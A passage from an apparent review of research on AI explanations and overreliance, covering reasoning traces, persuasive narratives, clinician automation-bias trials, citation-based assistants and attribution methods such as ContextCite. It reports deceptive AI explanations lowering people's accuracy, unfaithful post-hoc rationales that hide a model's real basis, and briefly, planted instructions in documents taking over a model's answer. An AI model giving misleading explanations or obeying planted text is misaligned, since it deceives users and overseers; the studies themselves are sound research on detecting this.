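| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 points |
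| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 points |

According to the paper's summary, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The paper's table gives little support for this claim. Compared with showing the answer alone, one-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points and of correct answers by 13.6 points. The full reasoning trace increased acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged.

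The summary also states that only two-sided explanations improved how well people told correct answers from wrong ones. But the values in the last column, calculated from the published rates, are higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and they are as high with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation.

In this study, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation.

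Palod and colleagues compared each of the other conditions only with the two-sided explanation, so their significance tests do not show whether people accept wrong answers more often with a one-sided explanation than with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the effect of one-sided explanations anywhere between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 18. The true range is wider, because each person judged several wrong answers and those judgments are not independent. One-sided explanations could therefore do substantial harm that a study of this size would miss.

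Two of the 12 tests on participants' judgments were significant. People accepted wrong answers more often with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and they made fewer correct judgments when they saw the answer alone than when they saw two-sided explanations (p = 0.032). When the researchers estimated these differences with a simpler method that didn't model individual people and problems, the uncertainty ranges for both included zero, so two-sided explanations are promising but the evidence for them is weak.

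In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The explanation's case against the answer listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to divide by two, but did not identify an actual one. A reader could use the list to check the answer, which suggests how a two-sided explanation might help. However, the two-sided explanation is no more faithful than a one-sided one, because its writer also worked only from the problem and the answer.

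### Narratives about predictions

The results were less favorable when people judged predictions instead of exam answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they were right.

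The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. The increase for the persuasive style was not quite significant, and the effect seemed to weaken with the extreme style, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues then analyzed correct and incorrect predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at rejecting incorrect ones. With explanations, acceptance of incorrect predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of correct ones, which could explain why accuracy didn't improve even though most of GPT-4o's predictions were correct. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

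About 30% of participants did better than GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone, and 31% did with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. These differences were not significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text, but it did not make them more accurate.

*Quality Without Usefulness* suggests that narratives could do the most harm when the data are faulty. In one experiment, the electricity records were corrupted so that recent use looked far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones. This made the forecasts unreliable, but the narratives, written by another model, described the SHAP scores as if nothing were odd. The language models acting as judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the narrative and 15% with it. For normal forecasts, the narrative raised the share they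 correctly called reliable from 95% to 98%. The narrative seems to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, although people might react differently.

A bank that uses similar text in its fraud reviews could find that employees are most reassured when the underlying records are wrong.

### Explanations that argue for something false

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues had people rate how much they believed news headlines, then rate them again after an AI system gave an explanation meant to deceive. Their accuracy, measured by how close their ratings were to the truth, fell by 14 percentage points. They believed false headlines more and true headlines less.

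The 14-point difference is measured from the ratings people gave before hearing from the AI, so it includes the effect of hearing a false claim as well as any extra effect of the argument for it. Marusich and colleagues cite the 2025 published version of the work as evidence that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate explanations or no explanation.

These explanations were false in content, unlike the clause shown to the insurance customer. *Why Would You Suggest That?*, a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues, is closer to the customer's problem. According to Palod and colleagues, it found that when people saw each response by itself, they rated responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

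Users of most applications are in the same position, because they see one answer with one explanation. Equal ratings could mean that people were fooled, or that they judged only the quality of the response. Someone who likes a suggested headline may not care how the model came up with it.

### When people can look at the evidence

Some additions to an answer help people reject it when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources and took contradictions in an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

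The researchers then tested both features on 308 people, using responses from an imaginary model called Theta. They varied whether Theta was correct, whether it explained its answer, and whether it provided links. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

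People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not added these deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

The links in this experiment were probably better than those in many products, because the researchers had checked that the linked pages contained correct information (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). If Theta gave a wrong answer, anyone who opened a link could find the right one. Participants opened links for only 22–28% of the responses, so Warren and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit came from the reputation of the sources. Either way, the result doesn't carry over to a product that finds a page to match whatever answer it has given.

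Warren and colleagues gave 208 people claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, along with an AI system's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents of evidence that participants could open with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

Participants mostly named the documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the verdict was correct or came with an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents.

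This result is more reassuring than the others on written explanations, but it has limits. Participants will open the documents if they notice a flaw in the explanation, but may see no reason to if it is fluent and unfaithful. The researchers also removed the sources' names, though some participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were. In a real product, people might skip the reading because they see a familiar newspaper's name.

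Marusich and colleagues cite another reassuring result, from earlier work by Martens and colleagues. Narratives based on SHAP scores greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning, compared with the raw scores, without changing how often people agreed with the model.

### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is how easily people could check the answer. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues gave people unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit. An explanation is unlikely to cause overreliance when people don't need it to reach an answer. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, chose problems that most participants could not solve themselves.

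Whether users can detect a wrong answer also depends on the kind of question. An argument for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem must contain a mistake, and a high school graduate may notice it. That could be why one-sided explanations in the exam experiment increased acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. But suppose GPT-4o predicts that a student will pass because she studies ten hours a week and has never failed a class. If she fails, every statement in the explanation is still true, and the reader has no mistake to find. The insurance refusal has the same problem when the clause is real and seems to fit the photographs.

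The studies are harder to compare because the AI's accuracy differed between them. DeepSeek-R1 was right on half of the exam problems that participants saw, whereas GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time in the prediction experiment. Someone who always followed the AI would have done fairly well in the prediction experiment but no better than guessing on the exam problems.

The studies also measured different things. Someone who rates their trust at 8 out of 10 may not act on the answer, and choosing to do more research is not the same as deciding that a verdict is wrong. Participants had little to lose, while professionals who use decision aids at work face greater consequences but may have less time to read each explanation.

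### What users believe about how the model decided

Most of these experiments would not detect the insurance customer's mistake. If an experiment measured only whether users accepted the model's decision, an appeal against a wrong refusal would count as a success, even if the customer appealed while falsely believing that clause 14 had caused the refusal.

Warren and colleagues' materials show how easily an explanation can create such a belief. Every explanation opened with "The parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict. A model wrote the explanations when instructed to justify the verdict from the documents, and the researchers added the opening where necessary to make the format consistent. They apparently had no measurement of which parts had influenced the verdict. They asked participants which information was useful, but this does not establish whether anyone believed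 the opening sentence.

Palod and colleagues came closer to measuring this belief. After each problem, they asked participants whether "the AI reasoning" had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The one-sided explanations, which scored highest, came from a model that had not seen that reasoning.

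The 83% may include participants whose beliefs were correct. In the published example about the integral, the one-sided explanation uses the same method as the trace, so a reader could learn roughly what DeepSeek-R1 had written without seeing it. Many exam problems have a standard solution, and two models will often find the same one. Participants may also have thought they were being asked whether the text made the solution clear. Still, most of them said that the text had helped them understand the model, though they could not know whether the method was the same.

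Feeling that they understand the model may also make users less likely to reject its wrong answers. Based on the published percentages, participants accepted about 43 of the 51 wrong answers for which they said the full trace had helped, and 11 of the 49 for which they said it had not. Some of this difference must arise because people who think an answer is correct are more likely to call its reasoning helpful. For one-sided explanations, the difference was much smaller, with acceptance rates of about 60% and 50%.

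Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people's beliefs about a model by having them predict its answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked what GPT-4 would say to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

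With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Errors therefore fell by about 5%, less than half the smallest reduction Mayne and colleagues found when language models made the predictions. The two studies used different questions, so the difference between people and models may not explain the whole gap. The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

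The participants' comments show how an explanation could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer. Other participants did better when the explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 then applied.

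Asking people to predict a model's next answer only indirectly tests what they believe caused an earlier one. Researchers could test this more directly with a model whose real reason they know, as in the hint experiments. They could show some people the model's answer alone and others the same answer with an unfaithful explanation, then ask both groups what would have changed it. For Dana's loan, they would ask whether paying off her debt would have led to an approval. If more people said yes after reading her letter, the researchers would have measured the false belief that made her lose a year.

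## Automation-bias studies of people at work

Most participants in the trust experiments were lay people. Doctors and claims handlers know more about the cases they judge, so they might notice when an AI system is wrong, and automation-bias researchers test whether they do.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what the aid missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the insurance case, the employee who reviews refusals makes a commission error by approving the assistant's mistaken refusal of a burst pipe claim. The employee makes an omission error if the assistant passes a claim with a forged invoice and the employee doesn't look at the claim because there was no warning.

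Explanations are more likely to help with commission errors than with omission errors, because they give the employee something to question. When the assistant raises no warning, there is often no explanation to read.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency occurs when people doing several tasks at once neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling. Both errors affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams.

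On this account, an employee with a long queue of claims is at greater risk than one with a single file, even if both see the same explanation. An explanation can also direct attention to the wrong place. For example, citing clause 14 directs the employee to the policy and the photographs, but gives no reason to look at the customer's earlier claims.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

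US regulators have suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from faulty models, since a clinician who sees what a model relied on can reject its advice. In a randomized trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarizes the trial.

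The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, which color the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

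| Change in accuracy from baseline | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the harm or none of it.

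When a model was responding to age, the heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the bias obvious and expected clinicians to notice it. The explanations were therefore reasonably faithful and should have seemed implausible to clinicians, but many followed the model's advice anyway.

Part of the reason may be that heatmaps are hard to interpret. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A colored patch over the spine marks the area that influenced the prediction, but clinicians can't tell from it that the model is using age. Some may have thought the heatmap was imprecise and the prediction sound. A sentence such as "The model predicts pneumonia because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the trial did not test written explanations.

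Clinicians who rejected the model's advice also still had to work out what was wrong with the patient, and a heatmap of the bones could not help with that. Most of the fall in accuracy came from commission errors, in which clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. The trial was a web survey, the participants were younger than average for the profession, and specialists who know more about such images might have done better.

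Heatmaps may also add little when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant, and all the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the gains. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

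### Are people and AI more accurate together?

If an AI system is more accurate than its users, it can improve their accuracy even when they follow it blindly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI would have done even better alone. They looked instead for complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

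Researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its answer and how confident it was. When the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

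On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages concealed these opposite effects. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on it less after seeing clear mistakes.

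The explanations for the logic questions were much like the swollen cabinet paragraph in the insurance case. The researchers found no automatic method that could write reasonable explanations, so one researcher condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers. Participants saw the argument for whichever answer the AI had picked. These arguments did not describe how the AI had decided, because they came from the book and the researcher.

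Doctors have also struggled to outperform the AI that advises them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials:

- Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In a second trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.
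- Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of the three trials. The trials tested the whole assistant, so they do not show what its explanations contributed. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

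### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how bad advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

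Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT even though they did not have to.

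The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the first group getting good advice for all six patients, rather than from bad advice making the second group do worse than they would have alone. Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them from bad advice.

Bad advice did much less damage in a trial of an AI system that helps pathologists interpret lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 paper, reports that adopting the AI's mistake reduced a pathologist's accuracy in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%). The rate is low partly because the AI made only 120 mistakes, of which those 12 cases are 10%. This is still reassuring, but an AI that was wrong more often could do more harm even if pathologists were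 just as careful.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an assistant that shows sources. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks, answers a question about skin disease, and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions as follows:

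1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. CORA's answer appeared with the passages it cited.
3. The physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer.
4. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from having a second chance to think. The researchers then looked at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

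| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time when they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well supported even when it lacks the evidence needed to show that the answer is correct.

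Relying on supportive passages was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supportive passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. Good citations therefore help physicians overall, but they also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions. More importantly, the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages, so the results do not prove that the passages changed anyone's mind. A physician who was already unsure might have found CORA's answer convincing and then judged its passages more generously. The researchers also didn't test whether the passages had influenced CORA's answer. Even a faithful citation could have led a physician to the wrong answer if CORA had misread the cited passage.

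Chanda and colleagues made the passages easier to check than most products do by highlighting the relevant sentences. They also required the physicians to rate each passage, whereas lay participants in earlier experiments seldom opened links. The physicians still often failed to reject wrong answers, so looking at the evidence isn't always enough to catch errors.

### When checking is worth the effort

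Overreliance on AI may be more a choice about effort than a fixed weakness. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so explanations gave people little reason to check.

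In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, and when the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in the easy or medium ones. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

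A simplified version of this account is that someone checks an answer if

*p* × *d* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is how likely they think it is that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, *b* is the benefit of catching it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose catching a wrongful refusal is worth £200 to the insurer. Studying the photographs takes £5 worth of the employee's time and reveals 80% of mistakes. If the employee thinks one refusal in 20 is wrong, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £200, or £8, so the employee makes it. After fifty refusals that each quote a fitting clause, the employee may think only one in 100 is wrong. The check now seems worth only £1.60, so the employee stops opening the photographs. Confirming that clause 14 is in the policy costs only a few pence, but it reveals no mistakes if the application always quotes a real clause.

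An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance by making a useful check easier, and increase it by making the AI seem more reliable. The maze experiments could show mainly the first effect, because the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible error. The route also justifies the answer, because an exit reached without crossing a wall is right however the AI found it.

Most professional decisions are harder to check than the solution to a maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. Jabbour's trial fits this view, since a clinician who noticed the highlighted bones still could not determine the diagnosis from the heatmap.

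### What a reviewer can check cheaply

The explanations that applications add differ in what they make easy to check.

| Explanation | Cheap check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Does the page contain the claim? | Whether the claim settles the case, and whether the model used the page |
| Templated reason | Is the stated fact about the person true? | Whether that fact decided the case |
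| Rationale from a second model | Does the argument contain an obvious mistake? | Whether the first model reasoned that way |
| Reasoning summary | Does it mention an improper reason? | What the summarizer or the original reasoning left out |
| Feature attributions in prose | Do the values match the record? | Whether the scores reflect what the model relies on |

Source lists work best for simple factual questions, because a user can check the answer by opening one source. On harder questions, like those in the CORA study, a physician must judge whether a relevant passage supports the answer.

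Templated reasons are often the easiest to check and the least useful. A loan officer can confirm Dana's debt in seconds and, since the figure is correct, has no grounds to object. Rerunning her case with less debt would show that the stated reason is false, but the officer's software may not allow it.

A second model's rationale helps less with an insurance claim than with a mathematics problem. To check the diagnosis of the swollen cabinet, someone has to examine the cabinet, which takes as much work as assessing the claim from scratch. A fluent rationale then mostly affects how reliable the assistant seems.

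Reasoning summaries and feature attributions are most useful when they reveal something improper, because an employee who reads that the earlier claims influenced the output can object at once. If nothing improper appears, the employee has no easy way to check whether the explanation is complete and accurate.

### Two explanations that look the same

Few studies compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones that are equally convincing. Bansal and colleagues came close with the reviews. Some participants saw phrases that LIME had picked to reflect the AI's reasons, and others saw phrases that a researcher had picked because they were convincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But participants preferred the researcher's phrases, so the two kinds of explanation weren't equally convincing. Accuracy also doesn't measure what participants believed about the AI.

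A test that holds persuasiveness constant needs more than one decision. Two reviewers who see the same refusal with the same clause have the same information, whether or not the clause caused the refusal, so any harm from an unfaithful explanation would appear in later decisions. Researchers could show one group fifty refusals by a model that applies the clauses, and another group the same fifty screens from a model that relies on earlier claims. Each group would then review new cases from its own model, including some wrong refusals. If the second group missed more of the wrong refusals, the researchers would still need to rule out that its model's mistakes were harder to spot.

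Simulated cases are another weakness of this research. The trial in Pakistan planted errors for half of the patients, whereas the lung pathology system was wrong in about 2% of observations. The cost-of-checking account predicts that people will check less when they expect fewer mistakes, so experiments with many errors may underestimate overreliance at work. Experiments also rarely reproduce the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey consider central to complacency. But they may also overestimate overreliance, because a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, and has a much stronger reason to check than someone filling in a web survey.

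## Tests of ways to make explanations less misleading

A company that runs a model can test a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. Some researchers have developed methods that use these reruns to produce explanations. Others leave the explanation as it is and try to change how people read it.

### Attribution by removal

Attribution by removal scores each part of a model's input by how much the answer depends on it. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one source at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. It needs a separate run for every source, and it can miss a cause that appears twice. If a customer's record mentions the earlier claims in both a table and a note, deleting either one leaves the other, so neither seems to matter.

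Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random groups of sources instead:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate how likely the model now is to write its original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, between 32 and 256 times in their tests.
5. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood from the sentences that were present. A sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

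The formula adds up the effects of the sentences:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

*p* is the probability of the original answer, *v* is 1 for a sentence that stayed and 0 for one that was deleted, *w* is the sentence's weight, and *b* is the starting value with every sentence deleted. The left side is the log-odds of the original answer. The researchers predict the log-odds instead of *p* because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to calculate by adding up effects.

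Suppose the insurance application gives its model the list of earlier claims, clause 14 and the plumber's invoice. After the refusal, the application reruns the case with some of these items deleted. All the numbers are invented.

| Items kept | Chance of "refuse" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 2 |
| Earlier claims and invoice | 88% | 2 |
| Earlier claims and clause 14 | 95% | 3 |
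| Clause 14 and invoice | 5% | −3 |
| Clause 14 | 12% | −2 |
| Invoice | 5% | −3 |

One set of weights fits every row:

log-odds of "refuse" = −2 + 5 × (earlier claims) + 0 × (clause 14) − 1 × (invoice)

The earlier claims pushed the model strongly toward refusal, the invoice pushed it slightly toward payment, and clause 14 had no effect. An application with these scores could not justify presenting clause 14 as the reason.

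With three items, a developer could try every combination. With 98 sentences, as in one of the researchers' examples about the weather in Antarctica, that is impossible, and 32 runs are too few to pin down 98 weights by ordinary methods. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which looks for weights that fit the data but adds a penalty for their total size:

minimize Σ(actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λΣ|*w*|

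The penalty sets most of the small weights to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, which the researchers found was often the case. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the formula quite accurately predicted the effect of deleting both.

The researchers tested the method on two small open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Even with 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and a simple average of the models' attention. When documents contained planted instructions that took over the model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This last result is good evidence because the researchers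 knew the cause in advance, as in the hint experiments.

A source that influenced an answer may not support it, for example because the model misread the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see this mismatch as useful, since an answer is probably less reliable when the sentences that most influenced it don't support it. They found that Llama-3-8B assessed the correctness of its own answers more accurately when given only the sentences scored as most influential than when given the whole document.

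### Making removal cheaper

Each deletion requires another pass through the model. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through long conversations with AI agents, reports that ContextCite needs 64 passes per explanation, while methods that read the model's attention need one. An insurer could afford the extra computing for a disputed refusal, but a company running a free chatbot probably couldn't for every reply.

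*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out in three ways. It saves intermediate results that many runs share, which roughly halves the work. It scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that score highest. It also uses a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Together, they can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

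The stand-in's scores should be read with care because they describe what the small model relies on. Liu and colleagues found that these scores correlated strongly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. But if the large model does something unusual that the small one doesn't, such as refusing customers with earlier claims, the stand-in could miss it. One of their designs reduces this risk by using the small model only to discard unimportant sources and the large model to score the rest.

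Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the deletions once, on a set of training examples. A language model has many attention heads, components that each draw on earlier text in a different way, and only some of them are good indicators of which text influenced an answer. The method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each head by predicting the effects of deletions. It can then score the influence of earlier text on a new answer from the attention weights alone. Its scores were about as accurate as those from repeated deletions and took much less computation. The researchers also used AT2 to find which sentences in a chain of thought had influenced the final answer, which could help a developer decide what a reasoning summary must keep.

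*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, in which the number of model calls does not grow with the prompt's length. Ordinary leave-one-out would need 100,000 calls for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The new method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the calls. Each call does more work than an ordinary one. The guarantee on the error depends on an assumption called stability, roughly that interactions among larger and larger groups of words matter less and less. Liaw and colleagues found signs of stability in a model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in most commercial assistants.

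### When the model already knows the answer

In principle, deleting the documents should reveal an answer that came from memory, because the deletion would make no difference. Abbas and colleagues checked this with the answers from their fact-changing experiment, where they could tell whether Qwen2.5-7B had relied on its memory or on the documents. They measured how well each method separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, with 64 deletions per answer, scored 0.507. Only 35 of the answers came from memory, so the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.41 to 0.61), but even a score of 0.61 would mean poor separation.

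The researchers attribute the problem to repeated information. If three documents give the same date, or the model has also memorized it, deleting one document barely lowers the probability of the answer, whichever source the model used. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the deleted document.

The researchers got better results by comparing the model's ratings of possible answers at the disputed number when it had the documents and when it didn't. This method scored 0.79 on average across six models. But so few answers came from memory that at best 45% of the resulting warnings were right, so an application that displayed them would raise mostly false alarms. The researchers also concluded that the signal reflects what was in the model's memory more than what the model used to answer.

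This problem is worst for well-known facts, such as the capital of Germany. A model has no memory of a particular customer's claims, so removal should work better for the insurance refusal. Even then, removal can only score causes that are in the input. If training made the model more likely to refuse claims with handwritten invoices, deleting the invoice may show that it affected the decision, but not why.

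### Choosing the evidence before writing

Developers can instead try to prevent post-rationalization by making the model pick its evidence before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model copies relevant passages from the documents, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group. The passages in each group become the citation for that sentence.

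The researchers tested this method on question answering with Google's Gemini and compared it with a standard method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. An automatic checker found that the cited text supported 79% of sentences, up from 50% with the standard method. Cited text per sentence fell from about 2,150 tokens to 65, and the effort people needed to check the facts fell by more than half. For summaries of several articles, the share of supported sentences fell from 89% to 80%, so the shorter citations sometimes left out something the reader needed.

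An application can guarantee that these quotations are real. Slobodkin and colleagues search the documents for each passage the model selects and discard any that they can't find word for word. In another version, they restrict the model to copying text from the documents. Either method would stop an assistant from inventing a clause.

Neither check establishes that the quotation influenced the answer. The model writes each sentence with the selected passages highlighted within the surrounding document, so it can draw on the text around them or on its memory. The model may also have effectively made its decision before it selects a quotation. Suppose the insurance application asks the model to quote the relevant clause first and then decide. The two earlier claims could already make a refusal likely, and the model could pick clause 14 because it fits a refusal. The customer would then see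 a real quotation that had no effect on the decision, even though the model chose it before stating the decision.

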